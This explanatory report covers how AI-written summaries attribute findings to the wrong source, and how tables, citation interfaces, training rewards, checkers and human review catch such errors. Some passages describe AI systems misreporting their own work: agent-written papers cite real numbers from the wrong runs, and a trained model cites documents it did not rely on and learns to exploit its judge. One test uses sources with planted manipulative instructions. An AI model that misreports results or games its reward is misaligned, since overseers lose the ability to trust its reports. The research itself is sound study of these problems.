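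Guan's test better isolates the effect of when citations are added. One version of CAMS kept the same table and writing step but left out the identifiers, and a program then matched each finished sentence to the table. Citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%. But 11% of sentences had no citation, and the rest cited fewer passages, because the program tended to find one good match and miss the others. So citing while writing improved accuracy slightly and completeness more.

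Repairing citations after writing can also make a text look better than it is. Chaganti tried removing unsupported claims, rewriting them, and giving them new citations. Each method raised the share of supported claims from 44% to 66–69%, but the share of the authors' own sources that the briefs cited fell from 39% to 27–30%. It is safest to attach the row's label while writing and check it afterwards.

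### Interfaces that return the quoted passage

Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who use Claude, describes a feature that handles part of this procedure. The software splits each document into sentences, then attaches the exact passage, its location, and the document's number and title to each cited part of Claude's answer. Claude outputs only a reference in a fixed format, which a program uses to find the passage, so the quotation uses no output tokens.

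A reader who sees "a fall of 12 mmHg" next to a passage from trial B that gives 5 mmHg can spot the error without opening the report. The software doesn't prevent such errors, though. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain valid pointers to the documents provided, but a pointer can be valid and still lead to the wrong trial.

The feature can also fill in an extraction table. Anthropic advises developers to ask for one line per field, such as "population: 60 patients over 75", so that each value gets its own citation. Asking only for JSON, a common format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. The developer's program should check that every field has a value and a citation, because the feature guarantees neither. Scanned documents without readable text can't be cited. Neither can the title or notes that a developer adds to a document,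 so a population recorded only in those notes would have no passage to cite.

There is little independent evidence of the benefits. Anthropic (2025) reported at launch that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to zero. Neither figure separates wrong-source errors from other problems.

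### Asking every source about every claim

A table of findings shows what each document contains, but not how the other documents bear on each finding. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) presents a method that records this, called Truthful Text Summarization. A model drafts a summary, splits it into claims, and records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The method uses these stances to score the sources, discards those with low scores, and writes a new summary from the rest.

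A source could score well by influencing which claims it has to answer, so the claims used to score it come only from other documents. To score source *i* against source *j* on claim *k*, the method also picks two different claims, *l* and *m*, and calculates:

score = *S*(*i* on *k*, *j* on *k*) − *S*(*i* on *l*, *j* on *m*)

*S* is 1 if both sources support their claims or both contradict them, and 0 otherwise. The source's final score is the average over all claims and all other sources.

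The subtraction removes credit for uninformative agreement. Suppose two careful sources both support the same two of four claims and contradict the other two. Their verdicts always match when compared on the same claim, but match only a third of the time when compared on two different claims, so their average score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If two sources contradict every claim, their verdicts always match in both comparisons, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. A simple majority vote would reward both pairs of sources equally.

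Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions. Each question came with seven artificial sources, including one with a plausible false answer and one with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer:

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
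| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, they added four sources that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring ranked these four highly and placed the manipulative source above honest ones, while the new rule scored the four near zero. The method cost about seven cents per question.

The guarantees assume that the other sources are informative on average and make their errors independently. Huang points out that several retrieved pages may derive from one article. If those pages repeated the same false story, they would agree on particular claims and could score well.

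The method measures whether a source is reliable, so it doesn't prevent wrong-source errors. Trials A and B could both pass, and the final summary could still swap their results. Discarding sources that disagree could even harm a literature review, because trial B might score badly simply for being the only trial in older patients.

The stances themselves are more useful. For the claim that the drug causes dizziness in 8% of patients, the record would show that trial C supports it and trials A and B don't address it. A writer who checked the record would not write "the trials report dizziness in 8% of patients". Models often made this error in Belem and colleagues' tests.

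### Training a model to cite the right source

A developer who can train the model may be able to make it cite more carefully. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, list its evidence with citations and answer a question. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward.

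Rewarding only correct answers made the citations worse. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or whose citations did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues call this share the fabrication rate, but it also includes claims that should have been cited to another source. The model seems to have learned to answer from memory and cite documents it had not relied on, since its accuracy fell by only 5 points when the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones.

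They then added a reward for support. For each claim, another model estimates the probability that each cited source supports it, and the claim gets the highest of these probabilities. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support reward is their average. If even one doesn't, the support reward is −0.5. Leaving out two smaller terms, which concern the quality and number of searches, the total is:

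reward = (1 if the answer is correct and every claim passes, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × support reward

If the answer is correct and every claim scores 0.9, the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. If the model instead cites trial B for trial A's result, that claim fails and the reward drops to 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25, even though the answer is still correct.

With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. The share was 12.8% when the model could earn credit for a correct answer despite unsupported claims. Replacing the documents with irrelevant ones now lowered accuracy by 17 points, which suggests that the model had come to rely more on the documents.

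The reward discourages swapped citations because it compares each claim with its own citations. If a developer instead rewarded any claim that some retrieved document supported, citing trial B for the 12 mmHg would earn the same 1.45 as citing trial A, because trial A's report would be among those documents. The model would learn not to invent findings, but the reward wouldn't train it to choose the right citation marker.

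Chen and colleagues' reward can miss some wrong citations too. Since a claim gets the score of its best citation, a model could cite both trial A and trial B for the 12 mmHg without a penalty. One citation can refer to a set of five retrieved passages, and the reward might miss a swap within that set. The reward also checks each cited source separately, so it penalises a claim that needs two sources together. If the model that judges support makes systematic mistakes, training can teach the writing model to exploit them.

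### Does a table prevent real synthesis?

A synthesis should compare findings, explain why they differ and draw conclusions that no single source contains. A writer limited to what is in the table could produce accurate but disconnected sentences. CAMS would also delete some good conclusions, because it repairs or drops any sentence that its cited passages don't support.

A synthesis can combine sources that agree and still cite each one. CAMS merges matching claims from different articles into one row, so a single sentence can cite all the articles. When two or more articles supported a statement, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Slobodkin and colleagues' method and 31% for CAMS without merging. Grouping claims by similar wording could put "fell by 12 mmHg" with "fell by 5 mmHg" when studies are similar, so CAMS merges two claims only if each follows from the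 other.

A conclusion that goes beyond the sources needs its own row, which names the findings behind it:

| Row | Type | Based on | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Writer's inference | A1, B1 | The drug may work less well in patients over 75. |

The text might then read: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg in 400 adults [A1] and by 5 mmHg in 60 patients over 75 [B1]. We infer from these results that it may work less well in older patients, although neither trial compared age groups." If the writer replaced "we infer" with a citation to [A1, B1], readers would think the conclusion appeared in the trial reports. A simple calculation, such as adding 400 and 60 patients, doesn't need this label because anyone can repeat it from the two rows.

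Keeping the inference separate also makes it easier to challenge. A checker can confirm A1 and B1 against the reports and then ask whether the conclusion follows. Here, it follows only weakly. If the drug worked equally well in both groups, a difference of 7 mmHg or more between the trials would still arise by chance about 9% of the time, given the standard deviation of 15 mmHg assumed earlier for the meta-analysis.

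The table leaves out whatever the extractor didn't consider important. Trial B may have used a lower dose, which would explain its smaller effect, but a table without a column for dose wouldn't show that. When a writer needs a detail the table lacks, the remedy is to return to the reports and add the missing column or row before writing the sentence. Adding the detail from memory would again risk attributing it to the wrong report.

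## Checking citations with software

Software can run four kinds of check on a citation, listed here from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Check | What the software compares | Does it catch a wrong-source attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| The reference exists | The reference and a database of publications | No |
| The topic matches | The subject of the claim and the subject of the cited source | Only if the cited source is about something else |
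| The source supports the claim | The claim and the text of the cited source | Yes, but it can't tell the error from an invented claim |
| No other source fits better | The claim and every other available source | Yes, and it can find the right source |

If a summary attributes trial A's fall of 12 mmHg to trial B, the citation passes the first two checks because trial B's report exists and covers the same drug. It fails the third because that report gives a fall of 5 mmHg. The fourth, the cross-source check, finds the 12 mmHg figure in trial A's report. None of the four catches an accurate sentence about the wrong drug unless the software also receives the user's question, as in the check Caruzzo and colleagues propose.

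Current checkers are good at detecting citations to unrelated documents but much less reliable when the wrong source resembles the right one.

### What the cheap checks miss

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches scholarly databases for the closest match to a reference and uses a language model to compare the details. The program correctly classified 88.9% of a set of physics references as exact, real but with wrong details, or nonexistent. Khajavi and colleagues state that it does not test whether a paper supports a claim.

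The accuracy of even this simple check depends on the tool. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested checkers on references that ChatGPT had written. A tool that looked references up in databases caught every fabricated one, while language models caught between 35% and 96%. The models also wrongly flagged between 3% and 86% of the valid references.

A reference can pass a software check and still be the wrong one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper did not support the claim in 10.6% or 15.9% of cases, depending on which of two models judged them.

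Checking that a cited page matches the claim's topic helps only a little more. For *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a test report with 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. According to human-reviewed labels, 79.3% of the cited pages were relevant to the claim, but only 18.4% supported its facts. *Cited but Not Verified* found a similar gap in reports without planted errors.

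### Tracing a number to the right experiment

*Beyond fabrication* is the most detailed study of wrong-source errors. Its sources are experiment records, such as one line in a results file, rather than publications. The records come from a benchmark that had nine AI agents each try to write a paper on each of 15 open research problems and kept all the files they produced.

The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. The remaining 211 break down as follows:

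- 158 were traceable to the result the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files only for a different experiment, metric or run.
- 6 appeared in no record that could support them.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The share falls to 81% after reweighting to correct for how the researchers chose the sample. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different run. Another paper credited its own method with a score that belonged to the baseline that method was meant to beat.

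The obvious automatic check is to search for a number anywhere in the agent's files. This check accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. After reweighting, it accepted 87% of unsupported numbers in one evaluation sample and 95% in the other.

That check fails partly because the files contain so many numbers. The researchers changed the last digits of each number to make it certainly wrong, and 88% of the resulting values also appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and an annotator might label it wrong-source, so the count of 47 doesn't rule out invention by itself. The kinds of error are better evidence, because a mean swapped with a standard deviation, or a method with its baseline, looks like a mix-up. The researchers report that only a few of the matches were to unrelated lines, such as a timer.

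#### Context scores and decoys

The researchers built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the label of the matching record. It doesn't use an AI model. If *C* is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words in the record's label and file path, the score is:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap with everything. If several records contain the number, the checker uses the highest score, which must be at least 0.12.

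The checker then repeats the scoring with up to ten *decoys*, which are wrong values close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than every decoy. Without this test, a file full of similar results could seem to support almost any number.

For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A results file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

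The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of those 85 traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). But after reweighting, it certified only 23% of all the numbers. Of the numbers it didn't certify, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

A swap between two similar records could still get through. Suppose the blood-pressure trials' files contained these records:

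- "adults mean blood pressure fall": 12.4
- "older mean blood pressure fall": 5.1

A paper then states, "In older patients, mean blood pressure fell by 12.4 mmHg." The sentence has seven content words, and the label for 12.4 has five, three of which are also in the sentence. The score is 3 / (√9 × √7), or 0.38. If no decoy matches anything, the checker accepts the wrong number. The label for older patients fits the sentence better, with a score of 0.53, but the checker skips it because its value is 5.1. A developer could add a reverse search that finds the label that best fits the sentence and then compares the values.

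#### Comparison with a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best-matching records, the same evidence the annotators had started from.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears anywhere | 100% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 |
| Context score and decoys | 49% | 7 |

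Claude missed 19 of the 47 wrong-source errors (40%) but accepted no other unsupported numbers. The two methods work best together. Among the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review.

These results come from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. The method also needs labelled records, which most publications don't have. But a writer who has extracted findings into a table with a population column has created such labels and could run a similar check on the finished text.

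It may be simpler never to let the model retype a number. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system in which every number in a paper comes with a short program that recomputes it from the raw results. Two people checked 260 numbers in two of the system's papers and found no errors. However, they found only one error among 358 numbers in three papers by an ordinary agent, so errors were too rare for the test to show much benefit.

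### How well models judge support

When a citation points to ordinary text, as most do, a language model usually has to judge whether the source supports the claim. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges on their 624 pairs, using 19 kinds of planted error, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and exaggerated numbers. On factual support, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the confidence intervals all overlapped. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but cost did not predict accuracy.

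Similar F1 scores can hide opposite faults, as these counts, calculated from the published rates, show:

| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected (of 115) | Bad citations accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 | 12 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is rejecting good citations, because the judges rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the kind. That conclusion holds for GPT-OSS-120B but not for GPT-5.4-mini, which made more mistakes by accepting bad citations than by rejecting good ones. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore look at both error rates instead of F1.

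The test is also easier than telling three blood-pressure trials apart, because its planted errors include links to pages on the wrong topic and facts from a different topic, but no swaps between two sources on the same topic.

A legal test comes closer. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them in three ways. Some now cited an unrelated case, some cited another case from the same document, and some cited the right case but the wrong page. The second kind most resembles wrong-source attribution, because cases cited in one document often deal with related questions. Verma could make such swaps only for the court opinions. These are the results for five of the 14 model configurations on those opinions:

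| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 81% | 37% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 100% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92% | 61% | 35% |

The 14 models caught 93% to 100% of unrelated cases in opinions and briefs, and 74% to 93% of swaps within an opinion. They caught only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The true rates may be slightly higher, because some altered citations may still have supported the text by chance.

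The models often accepted a wrong page because it came from the right dispute. In one example, the text quoted a principle about reading statements in context, but the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something that does not appear on it. GPT-5 invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, so a reviewer should open the page instead of trusting the model's explanation.

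An ordinary text search could have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples included a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quotation was nowhere on the cited page.

Verma also tried instructing the models to check the specific page and any quoted words. On court opinions, this raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised the share of correct citations they flagged by 1 to 25 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best tradeoff, with a 15-point increase in wrong pages caught and a one-point increase in false alarms.

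The choice of checker can also change how accurate a system seems to be. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The checkers rated from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported. In a comparison of three of them, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. The paper also warns that giving a checker only the beginning of a source inflates the unsupported share several times over.

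### Finding the right source

When a citation fails a support check, software can look for a better one. Goo and colleagues built a system that ranks the other passages the writing model received, proposes the best match and repeats the check. It changes the citation to the new passage only if that passage passes. Otherwise, it marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

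The second check is necessary because the ranking relies on shared words, and a passage that contradicts a claim can share as many words with it as one that supports it. On questions with a known supporting passage, the ranking put the right passage first 69% of the time.

In real answers, most of the claims that failed had no better source among the passages, whereas Zhan and colleagues found that 34% to 67% of failed claims had support elsewhere. The systems and questions differed, so a developer should measure this share before relying on automatic repair.

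Goo and colleagues also show how to choose the score below which a checker flags a citation. Take *n* citations that people have judged unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such errors, flag everything up to the *k*th score, where:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 known errors and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. A new error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th known error.

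The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of easy errors, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. That threshold caught only 37% of harder errors, whose scores were much closer to those of supported claims. Confusions between similar trials are likely to be hard to catch too, so the known errors should include some of them.

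Nguyen and Bagci had better results in a very small test. They changed five citations in a finished paper so that each pointed to a paper that didn't support the sentence. In one, a sentence about loss functions that tolerate wrong labels now cited a paper on a different method for the same problem. A model that compared each sentence with the cited abstract flagged all five in each of three runs and usually named the right paper. It raised no false alarms on six unaltered citations. Abstracts often omit the detailed results that a literature review needs, though, so this check would leave many numbers unverified.

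#### Redirecting or removing a citation

A system can also correct the text without waiting for a person. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks page citations in scanned documents. A model reads the image and text of the cited page and decides from that page alone whether the claim is supported. If it isn't, the system checks up to two pages on either side. It redirects the citation if one of those pages supports the claim, and otherwise removes the claim.

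In a test set of 928 citations, 34% were correct at the start. The correction system raised this to between 87% and 90%, depending on the model, and kept about 92% of the correct claims. An older tool that could redirect citations but not remove claims reached 50%.

Redirecting was less reliable than these figures suggest. The right page was within two pages of the cited one for 69% of wrong-page citations, and the system found it in 68% to 73% of those cases, so it repaired only about half of all wrong-page citations. When the right page was farther away, the system could only remove the claim, even though the document supported it. In a test on real errors by AI models, 51% to 59% of redirected citations reached the right page.

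The study also shows why people should review a checker's test set. A program had labelled 2,468 citations by AI models as errors, but two annotators found that 450 were correct. Before this review, a version of the system that read only the text seemed better than the one that also saw the page. The text-only version had rejected nearly half of the correct citations, and the faulty labels had counted those rejections as successes.

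### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when most citations are correct. Suppose a report has 300 claims, 15 of them misattributed, and a checker flags 80% of the misattributed claims and 10% of the rest. It flags 12 of the 15 misattributed claims and 28 or 29 of the 285 correctly attributed ones. Only 12 of its roughly 40 flags are right, and it misses 3 misattributed claims.

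More generally, if a share *p* of claims is wrong, and the verifier catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then:

share of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. When errors are rare, the false alarm rate usually matters more than a small difference in how many errors the verifier catches. The next table applies Verma's rates for swaps within a court opinion to the same 300 claims. It is only an illustration, since the rates could differ for other kinds of text.

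| Verifier | Errors caught (of 15) | Correct claims flagged (of 285) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 22 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 14 | 37 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 99 | 12% |

GPT-4o would catch one or two more errors than Claude Opus 4.6, but a reviewer would have to read 113 flagged claims instead of 24.

False alarms do more damage if the software acts on them. If Qian and colleagues' system kept 92% of the correct claims in this report, it would lose about 23 of them and fix at most 15 errors. With so few errors, it would be safer for the software to flag a claim and suggest a better source than to delete the claim.

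## What human reviewers can check, and what oversight can rest on it

Nobody who receives a long AI-written report can redo all the reading behind it. But if every claim has a citation, a person can compare the report with its sources, so citations seem to make AI work something people can oversee. That argument needs three premises:

1. Readers open the cited sources.
2. Readers who open a source notice when it doesn't support the claim.
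3. The claims that readers check are typical of the ones they don't.

For ordinary readers, the evidence contradicts the first premise, is mixed on the second, and gives reason to doubt the third. A reviewer with a procedure and an hour or two can do much better.

### Do readers open the sources?

People rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. The real rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links and collected the overviews in April, when some may have cited different pages than in March.

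Most of those people had no particular reason to check, but even people judging an answer seldom do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine AI systems and evaluated the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a larger test in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). A check meant only hovering over the citation number, which displayed the page's address.

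*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US users of AI in which 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, although only 14 people said they always did. This is compatible with the low click rates, because someone who checks one answer in fifty does verify some of the time. Many check by looking up more information online, which can miss a wrong-source error. A search about the blood-pressure drug might confirm that it lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg without revealing that the cited trial found 5 mmHg.

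In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Researchers were more careful with references from AI tools, and 58 of 75 said they always looked these up, even when every detail seemed right. But looking up a reference only shows that the paper exists.

Some of the difficulty in checking AI summaries comes from the tools. Drug researchers who took part in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) tried to check AI summaries but found it difficult when nothing linked a claim to a passage in the source. The eight regular AI users interviewed by Warren and colleagues tended to prefer designs that showed an excerpt beside the claim.

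### Do they notice a mismatch?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from popular science articles. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw another AI model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, so they are approximate:

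| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| An AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

People who read the source caught most errors, while people who read an AI explanation missed more than half and were no less confident. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and a model with more neutral instructions might do less harm. Paragraphs worked about as well as the whole article for simple facts, but people with the whole article did best on answers that combined several pieces of information.

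These participants were members of the public, and the errors were invented, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Results swapped between trials could be harder to spot. If trial B's report mentions trial A's result in passing, a reader who searches that report for "12 mmHg" will find a match and may stop there.

Readers who don't open the source may treat the citation itself as a sign of quality. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 US adults and found that adding reference links increased trust by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. In a slightly more encouraging result, Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with random citations, taken from other people's questions, less than answers with relevant ones. Participants who had checked the random citations trusted the answer no more than one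 without citations. However, an address from an unrelated question is easy to recognise as wrong. If an answer cited the wrong one of three trials of the same drug, the address would still look right.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had compared two AI answers to their own question. They examined the citations in a sample of about 800 conversations. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.285, where 0 means no association), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and longer or more thorough answers may contain more citations of both kinds.

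Researchers seem to judge citations more strictly. *SciArena* (2025), which collected researchers' votes comparing answers to scientific questions, found a clear preference for correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that the voters, who had access to the sources, preferred fewer citations spread over more sources. In a smaller dataset, experts marked answers down when the citation numbers didn't match the reference list. Anyone can see that mismatch without opening a source, so the result doesn't show that the experts would have caught a citation to the wrong trial.

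### Are the checked claims typical?

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Perhaps they checked because they were suspicious, or perhaps what they found made them less trusting. If suspicion was the reason, the claims people check are not a random sample.

Suspicion is a poor guide to which claims are misattributed, because a claim credited to the wrong source is still a real finding with a working link, which gives a reader little reason to doubt it. Reviewers who check only suspicious claims therefore can't assume that the unchecked ones are more accurate. Someone who checks the ten oddest claims in a report and finds them all correct has learned little about the ones that looked normal.

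### What can happen when nobody checks

In March 2025, the solar contractor Wolf River Electric (2025) sued Google in a Minnesota state court. The government had never sued the company, but according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, customers had cancelled contracts after reading in Google's search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

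However, the attorney general had sued four solar lending companies, according to Ground News' *Solar Firm Sues Google over AI-Generated False Claims*. Google's AI Overview may therefore have attached a real lawsuit to the wrong company, though this is an inference. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, according to the complaint, none of the pages Google linked to mentioned such a lawsuit against Wolf River. If so, a customer who opened the links could have seen that they didn't support the claim before cancelling.

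Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million over an AI Overview that identified him as a sex offender. He also lost a concert because of the overview, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Neither account shows whether Google's model took the offences from a page about another man or made them up.

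A case in Munich looks more like fabrication than misattribution. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams, and ASIS International (2026) describes the connections as invented. The court ruled against Google, which disputes the decision.

### A review procedure

A reviewer can't check everything in a long report, but can choose what to check so that the result means something:

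1. **Check every claim the conclusion depends on.** If the report recommends the drug for people over 75, that includes every claim about trial B.
2. **Check a random sample of the rest.** Number the claims and let a random number generator choose. Choosing by eye favours claims that look suspicious.
3. **Read the passage for subject, population and number.** Does it concern the same drug and the same patients, and does it give the same result? Is the result the document's own, or is the document describing someone else's?
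4. **Reach a verdict before reading any AI explanation.**
5. **When a claim fails, look for it in the other sources.** Then check everything else the report credits to either document. If trial A's result has gone to trial B, trial B's may have gone to trial A.

Peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) similarly preferred to check critical citations themselves and leave minor ones to AI, though they doubted that its judgments were reliable. Software could usefully check claims outside the random sample, but its verdicts shouldn't replace the sample, which is the reviewer's only independent evidence about those claims.

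At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 99 claims would take about 55 minutes with excerpts or 75 minutes with whole articles. The articles in their study were short and written for the general public, so checking claims against clinical trial reports would take longer.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share *p* of a report's claims is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims include no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If 4.9% of all the claims were wrong, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.951⁶⁰ is about 0.05. So the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero.

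The same formula gives the number of claims to check for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. The last column assumes that the reviewer notices only 74% of the errors they check, the rate for people with the whole article in Irons and colleagues' experiment:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks needed by a perfect reviewer | Checks needed by a reviewer who notices 74% |
|---|---|---|
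| 10% | 29 | 39 |
| 5% | 59 | 80 |
| 3% | 99 | 134 |
| 1% | 299 | 404 |

These numbers are for a very long report. If a report has 300 claims and 9 are wrong, a perfect reviewer would need 84 checks instead of 99, because each check leaves fewer claims that could contain an error.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer draws each claim separately from the whole report. Many reviewers would find it easier to check every claim from a few sources or in one section. That works badly when errors cluster, as they would if a system had swapped the labels of two documents.

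Suppose a report has 300 claims, ten from each of 30 sources, and all ten claims credited to one source are wrong. A reviewer who picks three sources at random and checks all 30 of their claims has a 10% chance of including the bad source. A reviewer who checks 30 claims drawn at random from the whole report has a 66% chance of finding an error. Checking one random claim from each source, also 30 claims in total, is certain to find one.

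Clustering also makes a low overall error rate less informative. The report in this example has an error rate of 3.3%, but if the bad source is trial B, everything in the report about patients over 75 may be wrong. Even a random sample of 60 claims would miss all ten errors about one time in ten. A sample from one report is also weak evidence about the next, which may draw on sources that are easier to confuse.

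### Overseeing AI through summaries that AI has written

The same problem affects people who supervise AI systems by reading AI-written summaries of their logs, test results or research. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model. The old version refuses 98% of requests for dangerous help, and the new one 84%. A summary attributes the 98% to the new version and links to that version's results. The person approving the release sees a real figure and a working link, and approves a model that is eight times as likely as the old one to comply with a dangerous request.

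If a summary of agents' logs swapped the records of an agent that had followed the rules and one that had broken them, the supervisor would restrict the wrong agent. A research summary could make a safety method look effective by giving it another method's score.

This argument has no direct measurements behind it. The studies of search engines, chatbots and literature reviews did not test summaries of logs or safety evaluations, so they can't show how often such swaps happen there. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond fabrication*, which found that most unsupported numbers in agent-written papers were real values from the wrong place. It also notes that people often read an agent's report without seeing the code or logs behind it.

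Using another AI model to check the claims only partly solves this. The papers in *Beyond fabrication* came from a benchmark whose AI judge passed 21 of 135 submissions for integrity. When the researchers regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and setup, twice as many passed. The official judge also accepted at least one agent's headline numbers, although the researchers' own checker could not trace most of that agent's numbers. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns more generally that agreement between models is not independent evidence, since AI reviews of AI claims can spread a mistake without anyone verifying it.

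A supervisor also has to consider what the summary leaves out, which checking a sample of its claims cannot reveal. In the example of the two models, the summary may omit the 84% entirely. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, show that omissions can mislead even when individual facts are accurate. They searched for 13 disputed medical diagnoses. Google's AI Overviews always mentioned the controversy when the query was only the diagnosis's name, but only 56% did when the query asked for its symptoms.

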